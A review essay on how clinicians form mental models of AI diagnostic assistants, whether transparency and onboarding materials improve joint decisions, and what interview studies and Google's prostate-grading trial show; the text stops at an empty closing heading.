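# Clinicians' mental models of AI diagnostic assistants, and whether transparency improves joint decisions

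## What it means to understand an AI assistant as one understands a colleague

A pathologist assigns a prostate cancer to a grade group from 1 to 5 by judging how far the glands in the biopsy have lost their normal architecture. The grade group helps to identify the patients who need active treatment. When a biopsy falls on the border between two groups, the pathologist may show the slide to a colleague. Suppose the pathologist leans towards grade group 2 and the colleague says 3. The pathologist knows from years of shared cases that this colleague grades severely, so he gives the opinion a little less weight and reports a 2. If a lenient grader had said 3, he would probably have reported a 3.

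Clinicians talk about one another in this way. Xie, Chen and Gao (2019) interviewed six medical professionals in California for *Outlining the Design Space of Explainable Intelligent Systems for Medical Diagnosis*. The interviewees, including a pathologist who shows doubtful early cancers to colleagues, spoke of doctors' different "styles" of weighing evidence. *Significant Inter- and Intralaboratory Variation in Gleason Grading of Prostate Cancer*, a study of 35,258 Dutch patients, measured such differences and found that grading varies both between laboratories and within them.

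An AI diagnostic assistant can take the colleague's place by processing a slide, a scan or a written history and returning a grade, a diagnosis or a list of possibilities, which the clinician can accept or reject. In the first half of 2025, three specialists at two Dutch hospitals graded biopsies from 130 consecutive cases, first alone and then with the output of an AI system, Paige Prostate Suite. According to *Influence of artificial intelligence assistance on Gleason grading*, the grade group changed in 30 of the 182 samples that contained tumour, and by two groups in six of those. The study used the unaided grade as its reference standard, so it cannot show whether the changes were improvements. A specialist deciding whether to change a grade would want to know whether the software tends to grade high, and on what kinds of tissue it tends to fail.

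Pathologists interviewed for *Hello AI* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2019) compared what they wanted to know about an AI assistant to the "collaborative mental models" they form of colleagues, meaning their knowledge of a colleague's standards, leanings and fit with their own judgment. Researchers study how clinicians can form such a model of software, and whether telling them more about the software improves the decisions they make with it.

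### Mental models, alone and in teams

A mental model is a person's working picture of how something behaves, used to predict what it will do. The psychologist Kenneth Craik wrote of "small-scale models" of reality in 1943, and Philip Johnson-Laird popularised the theory in the 1980s (reviewed in *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, 2022). Team researchers often use Rouse and Morris's 1986 definition, in which a mental model lets people describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it works and why it is in its present state, and predict its future states.

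A mental model leaves out most of the system, and it can be useful even when it is wrong. The review cites the psychologist Donald Norman's example of people who press a calculator's clear key many more times than they need to. That habit is harmless, but a clinician with a similar superstition about an AI assistant could harm a patient. Researchers also cannot observe mental models directly. They infer them from what people say, though introspection is unreliable, or from what people do, though workload and fatigue also affect behaviour. Asking users how trustworthy an AI is may itself make them more sceptical of it.

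Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and Sharolyn Converse carried the idea over to teams in the early 1990s. Their hypothesis was that people who hold similar pictures of the task and of each other can predict what a teammate will need, and so can coordinate when there is no time to talk. In 1993 they proposed that an effective team shares four models:

- an equipment model, of the technology and how it works;
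- a task model, of procedures, strategies and what may go wrong;
- a team interaction model, of who is responsible for what and how members communicate;
- a team model, of each member's knowledge, skills, attitudes, strengths and weaknesses.

An AI assistant appears twice on this list. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of human-AI collaboration, puts how the AI works under equipment and what it is good at under the team. The pathologist's knowledge that a colleague grades severely belongs to the team model, and a technical description of the software would not provide the equivalent knowledge about an AI assistant.

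Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, tested the theory on 71 newly formed combat teams of the Singapore Army. Ten weeks after the teams formed, each soldier rated how closely related the statements were in each of the 91 possible pairs of 14 statements about tasks and equipment, then did the same for 14 statements about working together. Three weeks later, assessors scored every team on six military tasks. Teams whose members gave similar ratings did better, as did teams whose ratings were close to those of three experienced captains.

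A team's mental models can be similar without being accurate, since the whole team can share a mistake. Lim and Klein discuss earlier studies with mixed results on accuracy. One found that accurate mental models helped, one found no significant effect, and a third found the best performance in teams whose mental models of teamwork were both similar and of high quality. A pathologist using a computer program is very different from an infantry section, so the distinction between similarity and accuracy carries over better than the size of any effect.

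### What a clinician can share with software

Between people, a mental model is "shared" when one team member's model overlaps with another's. For a clinician and an AI assistant, the word has at least three meanings, which have been developed to very different degrees.

The clinician's picture of the assistant is a mental model in the ordinary sense. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* points out that two people can each adjust to the other, but where an AI's behaviour is fixed, there is a correct set of expectations and the human has to adopt it. Researchers can therefore score the accuracy of the clinician's picture by comparing it with what the software does.

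The assistant usually has little or no information about the clinician. The same review observes that an AI designed for one specific task makes no inferences about its users, so a slide-reading program produces the same grade for a trainee as for a professor. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, say the learning is often one-sided, and they recommend distinguishing between human mental models, machine representations and observably compatible action. Assistants built on large language models can draw on the conversation, but Lindley and colleagues cite evidence from 2024 that such models produced fewer of the clarifications and acknowledgements that people use to check that they understand each other. *Transforming clinical reasoning* sketches a "mutual theory of mind", still mostly a proposal, in which the software would build a profile of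 the clinician's knowledge, goals and biases and adjust its support to fit.

The clinician and the assistant may also have different information about the patient. The clinician may have examined the patient, while the assistant has only a slide or some typed text. A pathologist may know of earlier hormone treatment, which changes how prostate glands look, when the software has no record of it. The two can then disagree even if neither misjudged the evidence it had. Lindley and colleagues note that teammates don't need to know the same things, as long as they understand the differences well enough to coordinate. For the clinician, this means knowing what information the assistant had.

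It is still unclear how much any of this improves decisions. Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024), in *AI-teaming*, report that people in human-AI teams have weaker shared mental models than people in all-human teams. The evidence is slim, and in one of the studies the supposed AI teammate was a person, so participants were reacting to the AI label. Schmutz and colleagues found no study that quantitatively linked shared mental models in human-AI teams to performance. "Collaborative mental model" is a safer term than "shared mental model" because it refers only to the clinician's side.

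### Three kinds of transparency

Transparency, in the broad sense, is any disclosure that helps a user understand an assistant. Writers use the word loosely, often interchangeably with "explainability" or "interpretability". For clinicians, it is useful to classify disclosures by subject.

Facts about the assistant as a whole hold across cases. They include what its developers designed it to do, which patients and scanners supplied its training data, and how often and in which direction it errs. For example, it might grade half a group higher than a panel of experts does. A case-level explanation gives a reason for one output, such as a heat map of the parts of an image that most influenced it, a set of similar past images, or a paragraph of written reasoning. Confidence is the stated probability that one output is right, such as 70% for grade group 3. It is informative only if it is well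 calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are correct.

Heat maps, error rates and confidence scores provide different information, and none can replace the others. A heat map over the suspicious glands may look the same whether the software grades severely or leniently. An error rate of one in ten does not show which slides the software got wrong. A confidence score may prompt a second look, as *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* recommends, but it does not show the clinician where to look unless it comes with a reason for the doubt.

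Facts about the whole system may stop being true in the next hospital. Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model*, cite analyses of radiology models in which fewer than 6% kept their original performance when tested on outside data. They argue that success with one condition, task and care setting is minimal evidence about another. A colleague who moves to a new hospital keeps most of their habits, but software may behave less consistently.

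### Must clinical AI explain its answers?

Most of the argument in medical ethics has been about case-level explanation. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications from a six-year period and found no consensus or movement towards one. One camp follows London, who ranks accuracy above explanation because a less accurate tool leads to worse health for patients. The other follows Floridi, who would add explainability to the four established principles of biomedical ethics: autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice.

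London and those who share his view point out that doctors already prescribe paracetamol and many antidepressants because trials show that they work, even though the mechanism is partly or wholly unclear. Critics answer that a drug that works in one hospital usually works in another, but a model may not stay accurate. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists in development but could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand, where the lighting was poor. Critics add that a doctor prescribing lithium at least knows what went into the decision, and can hold back if the trials included few patients like this one. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a clinician can run the same check on an unexplained model by comparing the patient with its training data. The reply seems right, but it depends on somebody having disclosed what those data were, which is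 itself a kind of transparency.

Explanations might also expose errors. A common example is a model that treated asthma as protection against severe pneumonia, because patients with asthma had received intensive care and so had done well. A doctor who could see that rule would distrust it. London objects that the model correctly predicted death under standard care. Even if so, anyone using it to decide who can safely go home would need to know that its predictions assumed standard care, which is a fact about its design. Blackman and Veerapen doubt that clinicians would catch such errors in practice. They cite findings that clinicians struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones, and one of the works they review adds that an explanation can itself be wrong.

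Blackman and Veerapen also offer a mathematical argument. Explainable algorithms are a subset of all algorithms, and the best member of a subset cannot outperform the best member of the whole set, so requiring explanations can never raise the best attainable performance and may lower it. This is correct but weaker than it seems, since the best explainable algorithm may perform as well as the best overall. The argument also compares the best possible algorithms, while hospitals choose among those that exist, and some researchers hold that a model simple enough to follow can be more stable from one setting to the next. Finally, the algorithm that scores highest alone may not be the one that most helps a clinician working with it.

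Opponents of requiring explanations for informed consent point out that patients have always agreed to treatment based on its risks and benefits, and that doctors treat illnesses of unknown cause every day. Defenders answer that respecting patients requires a conversation, and that a doctor who cannot say how a diagnosis was reached has little to contribute to it. Blackman and Veerapen think much of this worry applies only to software that decides alone. A clinician who uses an unexplained output as one piece of evidence among several can still give the patient reasons.

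Open disagreement is the hardest case. The pathologist with the severe colleague resolved such a disagreement without asking for reasons, just by knowing how the colleague grades. The claim in one reviewed work that a physician may have no rational way to resolve a disagreement with an unexplained AI is therefore too strong. Still, the pathologist could have asked, and the colleague might have pointed to a gland that the pathologist had overlooked. Experiments are needed to determine whether the explanations that software produces help in a comparable way.

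### How reliance goes wrong

Over-reliance means following the assistant when it is wrong. For example, liver-cell cancer and bile-duct cancer within the liver can be hard to tell apart under the microscope. A pathologist might correctly suspect bile-duct cancer, then switch after seeing the software's answer of liver-cell cancer. The mistake matters because transplantation is an accepted treatment for liver-cell cancer but is often ruled out for bile-duct cancer.

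Under-reliance means rejecting the assistant's correct answer in favor of one's own wrong one. For example, a dermatologist who has seen too many false alarms might dismiss a correct melanoma warning and call the mole harmless.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking. For example, a radiologist might only glance at a chest X-ray because the software flagged nothing, and miss a small nodule. This tendency is one cause of over-reliance, a term that describes what happened in a particular case.

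Anchoring happens when the first opinion someone sees pulls their own judgment toward it. For example, a pathologist who would have graded a slide 1 gives it a 2 after seeing the assistant's 3. The pathologist didn't accept the assistant's grade but was still influenced by it, as they could have been by a colleague's.

Usage of the terms "overtrust" and "overreliance" varies. Shaikh and Eppich (2026), in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, use "overtrust" for uncritical acceptance and "overreliance" for seeking or following AI input that adds nothing.

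Counting how often clinicians change their minds is not enough to tell these errors apart. In *iSight* (2026), pathologists labelled stained tissue and then saw the labels from an AI model, also called iSight. In one dataset, they kept their own label in 137 of 216 disagreements with the model about the stain's location, and in 196 of 275 about its intensity. These counts alone can't show under-reliance, because keeping a label is under-reliance only when the model was right and the pathologist wrong. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) separates cases by whether the physician began with the right diagnosis. Physicians who began with a wrong diagnosis corrected it after advice from a language-model agent in 35.4% to 47.2% of cases, depending on the physician. Some who began with the right diagnosis adopted a wrong one.

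### Why the question matters in 2026

AI alone now often scores higher than the clinicians it assists, and giving clinicians access to it does not reliably close the gap. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes a randomised trial in which a large language model performed strongly by itself, but access to it did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians.

Careless disagreement also does more harm when the assistant is strong. Suppose the assistant is right in 90 of 100 cases and the clinician alone in 75. Following the assistant every time gives 90 correct diagnoses. A clinician who overrules it in 20 cases can get at most 90 right, because only 10 of its answers are wrong, so at least 10 of the overrulings replace a right answer with a wrong one. To do better than 90, the clinician has to overrule it rarely and mostly when it is wrong, which requires knowing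 fairly precisely where it errs.

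## Finding out what clinicians need to know

Clinicians can be asked what they need to know about an assistant, but people find it hard to list questions about a tool they have never used. For *Hello AI*, Winter and Wilcox and their co-authors at Google interviewed 21 pathologists in a laboratory before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions for prostate cancer. Beforehand, a pathologist can raise the questions a newcomer already has. With the predictions on the screen, they can ask why a particular slide got its grade, and afterwards they can say what would have helped at the start.

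The network was a 2019 image model, much narrower than the assistants of 2026. The pathologists were interested in the reasoning behind its individual predictions, but before starting work they also wanted basic facts about the network as a whole.

### Four kinds of information

In a follow-up paper, *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, the same team (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) sorts the requests into capabilities and limitations, functionality, medical point of view, and design objective.

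Capabilities and limitations include how well the assistant does overall and on material that pathologists find hard, such as crushed tissue or cancer growing in a cribriform (sieve-like) pattern. An overall score can hide poor performance on hard slides. If nine slides in ten are easy, an assistant could get all of those right, fail on every hard one and still be 90% accurate. Pathologists are also most likely to want a second opinion on the hard slides.

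Functionality means what the assistant works from, for instance whether it has access to the patient's history, including any earlier hormone treatment.

The participants in *Hello AI* wanted to know the network's medical point of view, including who had labelled its training slides and whether it leaned towards severe or lenient grades. No laboratory test settles the correct grade of a prostate cancer, and pathologists differ. Google Research's *Improved Grading of Prostate Cancer Using Deep Learning* cites studies in which they disagreed in 30% to 53% of cases, and a participant in *Improving Workflow Integration with xPath* (2020), a study of another pathology assistant, remarked that colleagues might set different thresholds for calling a finding positive. A network learns to grade from particular pathologists' labels, so it tends to pick up their habits. A good test score may not reveal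 this, because a severe network will look accurate if severe graders labelled both the training slides and the test slides.

The design objective is what the developers optimised the assistant to do. They may have designed it to work alone, to work with a pathologist, or to make up for common human errors. They also have to trade sensitivity, the share of cancers it flags, against specificity, the share of healthy samples it leaves unflagged. Suppose 100 of 1,000 samples contain cancer, and the developers accepted a specificity of 80% to reach a sensitivity of 99%. The assistant will flag 99 cancers and 180 healthy samples, so only about a third of its flags are correct. Of the 721 samples it leaves unflagged, only one contains cancer. A pathologist who doesn't know about the trade-off could easily conclude from the false alarms that the assistant is inaccurate and start ignoring it, even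 when it leaves a sample unflagged, which is when it is most reliable.

### How far the comparison with colleagues goes

The pathologists compared the assistant to colleagues who give second opinions, which explains why a biased assistant can still be useful. Pathologists who are warned that the software grades severely can correct for it, as they would for a severe colleague.

Software also makes mistakes that no colleague would make. Cai and colleagues give the example of a model that marks one half of a gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy. Experience with human graders doesn't prepare pathologists for such an error, and those who see it may stop trusting a model that is reliable on most other slides.

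Pathologists also acquire this knowledge differently. A pathologist learns how severely a colleague grades by seeing where they disagree and by how much. It is unclear whether a pathologist who is simply told "this software grades severely" would correct for it by the right amount, and interviews can't settle the question.

### Wanting information and deciding better with it

*Hello AI* is good evidence that experienced pathologists have these questions, and a developer who had planned to supply only heat maps could learn a lot from it. It does not show that pathologists who get the answers diagnose more accurately. The researchers recorded what experts in one specialty said, in a laboratory, about one company's software for one task. Giving pathologists the information they ask for can fail to improve their diagnoses for many reasons.

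Clinicians can easily ask for information in an interview, but reading it in a clinic takes time. *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, 2026) reports on 2024 interviews with eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts about what documentation should come with an AI model. Many of the clinicians said they were keen to learn about AI, but many also said that they or their co-workers wouldn't have time to read up on a model. They expected clinicians to skip or forget disclaimers.

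People may also ask for a fact that doesn't answer their actual question. One of the Dutch clinicians wanted to know how many patients were in the training data to estimate how good the model was. More data usually helps, but a model trained on a huge number of patients can still fail on a patient unlike them. Test results on patients similar to the clinician's own would be a better guide.

Clinicians sometimes ask a sensible question but can't use the answer. The Google team found that pathologists, who had asked about the model's strengths and weaknesses, could not use precision and recall (two standard measures of accuracy) to decide how to work with it. They didn't know their own error rates on the same kinds of slide, so they couldn't tell when the model was more likely to be right than they were.

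Information can also please clinicians without changing what they do. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), 24 intensive-care clinicians made decisions on real sepsis cases with advice from AI Clinician, a model that recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Explanations made the clinicians rate the AI as more useful and feel more confident in their own decisions, but did not appear to change how often those decisions matched its advice. Since the best treatment for an individual sepsis patient is often unknowable, the experiment can't show whether following the advice more often would have been better. *Hello AI* doesn't measure behaviour, and neither do studies of which explanation users like best. In *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, pathologists evaluated explanation methods in a simulation of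 prostate grading and preferred one called GC++. That preference is useful to an interface designer, but the study doesn't show whether anyone grades better with GC++.

A direct test would give the information to some pathologists, withhold it from others and compare their diagnoses. The Google team could have run such a test when they turned the 2019 findings into training materials for a trial. Twenty pathologists graded biopsies with and without the AI, and their grades agreed more closely with those of subspecialists when they used it. But all 20 had received the materials, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the materials from that of the AI.

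### What clinicians in other specialties asked for

Interviews outside pathology have identified many of the same information needs, with the strongest agreement on the model's inputs. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) watched five psychologists at a Danish online clinic try out PrISM, a small neural network that uses a patient's questionnaire answers to predict which of four conditions the clinic should treat. All five considered PrISM's inability to process what patients write in their own words a serious limitation. One explained that an application can look like a clear case of depression from the scores but a clear rejection after reading the text.

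Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, heard a similar complaint in 2025 from 16 staff who provide HIV care in South Carolina. After looking at a mock-up of a tool to predict viral failure, in which treatment stops keeping the virus suppressed, the staff said they needed more than laboratory results. They also judge a patient's risk by whether the patient has housing, can afford appointments and has a supportive family.

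The Dutch clinicians asked which patients were included in the training data and which were left out, so that they could judge whether their own patient was represented. One wondered whether a model trained only on patients with N1 cancer (a stage of spread to the lymph nodes) would still suit a patient with N2. In *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*, 4 of 20 clinicians doubted whether training data could cover the full range of neurological and psychiatric symptoms. The count is useful because "clinicians wanted" in an interview study can mean most of them or only a few. But it doesn't measure demand for information about training data, since some of the other 16 might have agreed if the interviewer had raised the point.

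Like the pathologists, the Dutch clinicians had trouble with the usual performance figures. Developers often report the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. One clinician objected that a model with an AUC of 0.88 can still have the wrong balance between sensitivity and specificity for the question being asked. Another could work out what an AUC value meant each time, but couldn't tell whether it was good.

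The studies conflict on case-level explanations. The pathologists in *Hello AI* put more emphasis on facts about the whole system. The Danish psychologists relied mostly on what PrISM displayed about each patient: a plot of how probable each condition was, with the uncertainty, and a chart of the answers that counted for and against. One of the invented patients, a man afraid of bridges, had low scores on every questionnaire. Several psychologists noticed that he had answered yes to a question about phobias only when they opened the explanation. Kelly and colleagues did not measure whether the psychologists' decisions improved.

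In the HIV study, Wu and colleagues conclude that participants mostly sought explanations when the AI's prediction differed from their own. If so, designers could hide explanations until a clinician disagreed, but the evidence is thin. The one participant they quote on this was describing what he or she might do, and no model had calculated the displayed patients' risk levels. Other participants wanted explanations for reasons unrelated to disagreement. One prescriber said that if half of a patient's risk came from having no transport, that would be the first thing to fix. But LIME, the method behind the tool's explanations, estimates which facts about a patient raised or lowered the model's prediction, so a prescriber can't learn from it whether arranging transport would lower the risk.

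The conflict probably comes partly from what the researchers asked and showed participants. The Google team asked how to introduce an assistant, so the answers were about introductions. Kelly and colleagues built their interviews around explainability, uncertainty and trust, and showed the psychologists a screen full of explanations but no figures on how often PrISM was right. The psychologists had little besides the explanations to base their trust on, and some said that evidence of PrISM's validity was still missing.

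The psychologists came to trust PrISM anyway, within limits. They would let it send clear cases on to an interview but not turn anyone away. Their trust grew with use, largely because it agreed with them. One psychologist trusted PrISM more because "it agrees with me", then added that both of them might be wrong. Kelly and colleagues warn that early agreement may reinforce confirmation bias. Another reason for caution is that PrISM's developers trained it on treatment choices made by psychologists at the same clinic, so it will tend to agree with the clinic's staff whether or not those choices were best for the patients. The psychologists found the shared data reassuring, but it should have led them to give agreement less weight. A pathologist who asks who labelled the slides is asking about the same problem.

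Needs also differ between individuals. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 16 Dutch interviews and criticised the original study's assumption that more and better information would lead to safe use. They concluded that no fixed package of information would suit every clinician. Some clinicians had learned by experimenting, without training. One would enter an age of 70 for a fit 80-year-old to see how a more vital patient might respond to treatment. This quickly shows how the output depends on age, but the prediction may not be right for the 80-year-old. The reanalysis used the same transcripts, so it reinterprets the existing evidence rather than adding to it.

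### Whom to ask, what to show and when

Volunteers are likely to be keener on AI than their colleagues. Of the 26 clinicians invited to the Dutch study, 8 took part, all from academic or specialised centres, and four of the five Danish psychologists were already experimenting with generative AI at home. Clinicians who know little about AI may be unable to say what they need, which is one reason why Mingels also interviewed AI experts. The experts knew less about clinical work, and one said that a developer without much clinical background can hardly judge which limitations are critical. Seniority also matters, because a study confined to specialists will miss what they no longer notice they know. Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024), in *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*, interviewed four students alongside 12 health professionals. Averaging the answers from a mixed group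 can hide differences between roles. In the HIV study, prescribers tended to be sceptical and support staff more trusting, and several participants gave high trust ratings without much justification.

A mock-up is cheap and lets researchers choose the cases, but participants can't discover the faults of a model that isn't running. They may also react to the mock-up's own defects. One prototype displayed LIME's raw output and numbered the patient's visits instead of dating them, and its designers, Wu and colleagues, suspect that the numbering lowered its scores for explainability. Real predictions, as in *Hello AI*, show participants real errors, but only those that come up in the session.

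Showing participants sample documents raises similar difficulties. Mingels used a Model Card (a short summary that developers write mainly for one another), a Model Facts sheet (modelled on the fact boxes for medicines) and the TRIPOD-AI checklist for academic papers. Participants liked the first page of Model Facts best and the Model Card least. But they all saw the documents in the same order, and one document used bullet points, another a table and the third continuous text. Participants may therefore have preferred Model Facts because of its layout or its place in the sequence.

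Asking clinicians what they need before they use a tool misses needs that they recognise only when they see the answer. The Dutch clinicians realised that class imbalance, meaning how unevenly the training patients are spread across categories, was important when they saw it in the TRIPOD-AI example, whereas the AI experts had raised it unprompted. If clinicians are asked after use, they may have grown used to the tool's shortcomings, and those who disliked it may not reply. In *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, 8 of 11 pathologists answered the final survey, each having reported at least 50 biopsies with AI. All eight felt confident using it, but only five found its output on Gleason scores, from which pathologists derive the grade group, easy to interpret.

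## Writing the introduction clinicians read before first use

In the 2019 interviews, pathologists told Google's team what they wanted to know about its prostate-grading assistant before using it. When the team started writing the answers, it found it didn't have many of them. Cai and colleagues describe in their 2021 case study how engineers, designers, project managers and doctors had to produce the answers together. They call the result onboarding materials, meaning what users read and see about an assistant before first using it.

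The assistant ran inside a digital slide viewer and displayed its predicted grades over the tissue image, and the pathologist could hide them. It used an image model from around 2019 that produced no written explanations for its grades.

### Facts the engineers did not have

Accuracy figures were of little use to pathologists who didn't know their own error rates. The engineers had already begun comparing the model with unassisted general pathologists, to show that it was worth having. The team extended that comparison and broke it down by grade.

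According to the review *Artificial Intelligence & Tissue Biomarkers*, a biopsy-grading algorithm by Nagpal and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Google's assistant, graded tumours correctly in 71.7% of cases, against 58.0% for general pathologists. It was no better than they were at recognising whether a biopsy contained tumour (94.3% against 94.7%). A pathologist who knew both results would give the algorithm more weight on the grade than on the presence of cancer, while one who knew only the grading figures might defer to it on everything.

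The team also had to label the kinds of slide that pathologists find hard. Experts had labelled the slides only with grades, so nobody could tell how the model did on crushed tissue. Adding labels would take a lot of expensive expert time, so the team put it off until the model's accuracy stopped improving. The engineers suspected that particular kinds of slide were responsible, and paid for the extra labels in the hope of fixing the problem. The labels covered sub-patterns of the most severe cancer, as well as artefacts (flaws in the tissue or slide that can look like disease). They also let the team tell pathologists where the model was weak. The pathologists' question alone had not justified the cost, and a developer whose model was still improving might never have answered it.

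The engineers already knew of some mistakes that no human would make, such as splitting one gland into a cancerous half and a healthy half, but nobody had written them down. Different engineers had built different parts of the model, and each knew some of its oddities, so the team gathered their anecdotes. In the materials, the team then explained that the model had learned to associate visual patterns with diseases without being taught any biology, and illustrated this with one or two baffling errors. They also warned that its predictions would look "blocky" because of how the engineers had implemented it. A list made this way includes only the errors that somebody happened to notice, and it doesn't show pathologists how common they are.

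Other facts were available but not in a useful form. The team wrote a set of questions for engineers and tried it on a different project. When asked what inputs the model took, an engineer answered "images and metadata", which is accurate but leaves a doctor to work out what is missing. The team changed the question to ask which inputs a doctor would normally consider that the model does not take, and which inputs the model takes that the user cannot see. The engineer then mentioned that the model had not learned from disease progression. A doctor who reads that knows to consider progression alongside the model's opinion.

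Some of the pathologists' questions led the team to change the model as well as describe it. Pathologists objected much more strongly to missed tumours than to false alarms, because they could check a false alarm but nothing would alert them to a missed tumour. The engineers retuned the model to miss fewer tumours and collected more examples of tissue that pathologists find tricky, including pre-cancerous growths. The team had already partly built the model, so they had to relabel data and retrain it. Cai and colleagues therefore suggest drafting the introduction early, starting with the parts that don't depend on a finished model, such as where pathologists themselves tend to go wrong.

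### A rule for one border

The most useful finding from the comparison of errors concerned the border between grade groups 1 and 2. Pathologists describe prostate cancer by its growth patterns, with separate, well-formed glands in pattern 3 and fused or poorly formed glands in pattern 4. A biopsy with only pattern 3 has a Gleason score of 3+3 and belongs to grade group 1. One with mostly pattern 3 and some pattern 4 scores 3+4 and belongs to grade group 2. The grade may depend on whether a few glands have fused or only look fused because of how the blade cut them. Doctors can often monitor a grade group 1 cancer without treating it, while grade group 2 more often leads to surgery or radiotherapy.

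General pathologists sometimes put grade group 1 cancers in grade group 2, and the model was good at telling the two apart. Pathologists wanted performance figures that started from their own first impression. For example, a pathologist who thinks a cancer is grade group 2 would want to know how likely they are to be grading too high, and how likely the model is to do the same.

The team answered with a rule that a pathologist who is unsure between grade groups 1 and 2 should consider the assistant's suggestion carefully when it has returned grade group 1, to avoid grading too high. The rule applies only when the pathologist is already in doubt, and it does not cover cases where the assistant returns the higher grade. It also does not require the pathologist to follow the assistant.

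The pathologist's own error rate strongly affects how often the assistant is right when the two disagree, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a pathologist is inclined to put 100 biopsies in grade group 2, and the assistant returns grade group 1 for 80% of those that are really grade group 1 and for 10% of the rest. If the pathologist often grades too high, perhaps 40 of the 100 are really grade group 1. The assistant then returns grade group 1 for 32 of those 40 and for 6 of the other 60, so it is right in 32 of 38 disagreements, or 84%. If the pathologist rarely grades too high, perhaps only 10 of the 100 are really grade group 1. The assistant then returns grade group 1 correctly for 8 biopsies and wrongly for 9, so it is right in only 47% of disagreements.

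The first pathologist should usually defer to the assistant, and the second has little reason to, even though the assistant's error rates are the same for both. Google's rule reflects the errors general pathologists make on average, so it probably suited some of its readers better than others.

### What the pathologists did with it

Google used the materials in a trial in which 20 pathologists graded prostate biopsies with and without the assistant. Before starting, they went through a slide deck on the interface, the training data, the qualifications of the pathologists who had labelled the data, the strengths and weaknesses of the assistant and of general pathologists, and how to use the strengths of one to offset the weaknesses of the other. They also received a short summary in each of the eight weeks of grading.

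The trial's main report is *Evaluation of the Use of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Pathologist Assessment* (2020), by David Steiner and colleagues. Pathologists agreed with the subspecialists' grade on 69.7% of biopsies without the assistant and on 75.3% with it. For biopsies that the subspecialists had put in grade group 1, agreement rose from 72.3% to 78.5%. The pathologists also worked faster and felt more confident with the assistant. Agreement with subspecialists is a reasonable standard for grading, but subspecialists disagree among themselves, and the trial did not measure whether patients did better.

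Because everyone had read the materials, the results can't isolate their effect, but they do hint at how much the rule contributed. The rule was meant to keep grade group 1 cancers from being graded too high, so if it had produced most of the benefit, agreement should have improved much more on those biopsies than on the others. Agreement improved by 6.2 percentage points on those biopsies and by 5.6 overall. Most of the gain therefore probably came from something else, such as seeing a good second opinion on every slide.

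After the trial, 17 of the pathologists completed a survey about the materials, and Cai and colleagues left out the other three. Many named the rule as the most valuable part. One described reconsidering a diagnosis whenever the assistant returned 3+3, and another had learned to avoid overdiagnosing 3+4. A few found the warnings about odd errors helpful because the warnings made them less startled when the assistant highlighted an artefact.

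Many also valued knowing that the developers had tested the model against urologic subspecialists. One said that without this background they might have been more inclined to ignore the model and keep their own first impression. Knowing about the testing gives a pathologist a reason to trust the assistant more on every slide, including those where it is wrong, whereas the rule identifies a situation in which the assistant's opinion deserves extra weight. Several pathologists said they would have trusted the assistant less without the introduction, but the survey can't show whether they trusted it more when it deserved more trust.

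Only 9 of the 17 participants mentioned the rule, despite the weekly summaries. One pathologist found the material hard to absorb "without seeing how the assistant tools are actually used", and another admitted they should have reread it after a couple of weeks. Some suggested bookmarking the summary in the browser. Cai and colleagues concluded that reminders should be part of the daily workflow, so users see the information when they need it.

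Cai and colleagues then compared how accurately the two groups had graded.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled the rule (9 pathologists) | 71% | 78% |
| Did not recall it (8 pathologists) | 69% | 72% |

Pathologists who recalled the rule did significantly better with the assistant than those who did not (p = 0.003), but the two groups did not differ significantly without it (p = 0.48). Cai and colleagues call this evidence that onboarding may have played a pivotal role, while acknowledging that they made the comparison after the fact and that it can't establish that recalling the rule caused the better performance.

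Nobody assigned pathologists to remember the rule, so those who remembered it may have been more interested in the assistant from the start. Interested pathologists would read both the slide deck and the assistant's output closely, and they could do better with the assistant even if the deck had never mentioned the rule. The similar scores without the assistant count against the idea that those who remembered were simply better pathologists. They don't rule out a difference in interest, because interest in the assistant would make no difference on slides graded without it. A comparison of 9 people with 8 could also easily miss a real difference in skill.

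Cause could also run in the other direction. The survey came after weeks of grading, so a pathologist who had changed several grades because of the assistant, and felt good about it, would have had more reason to remember the advice. "Recalled" also means only that a pathologist mentioned the rule when answering questions about the materials, and someone could have applied it every day but written about something else.

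The figures are also less striking as a measure of who benefited from the assistant. Those who recalled the rule gained 7 points from the assistant, and the others gained 3. Cai and colleagues found the first gain significant, but they report no test of whether the two gains differ. They also give only overall accuracy. If the rule was responsible, the extra gain should be concentrated on the slides it covers, where the assistant returned grade group 1 and the pathologist was hesitating over grade group 2. An analysis of those slides alone would be much more convincing.

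### What a randomised test would settle

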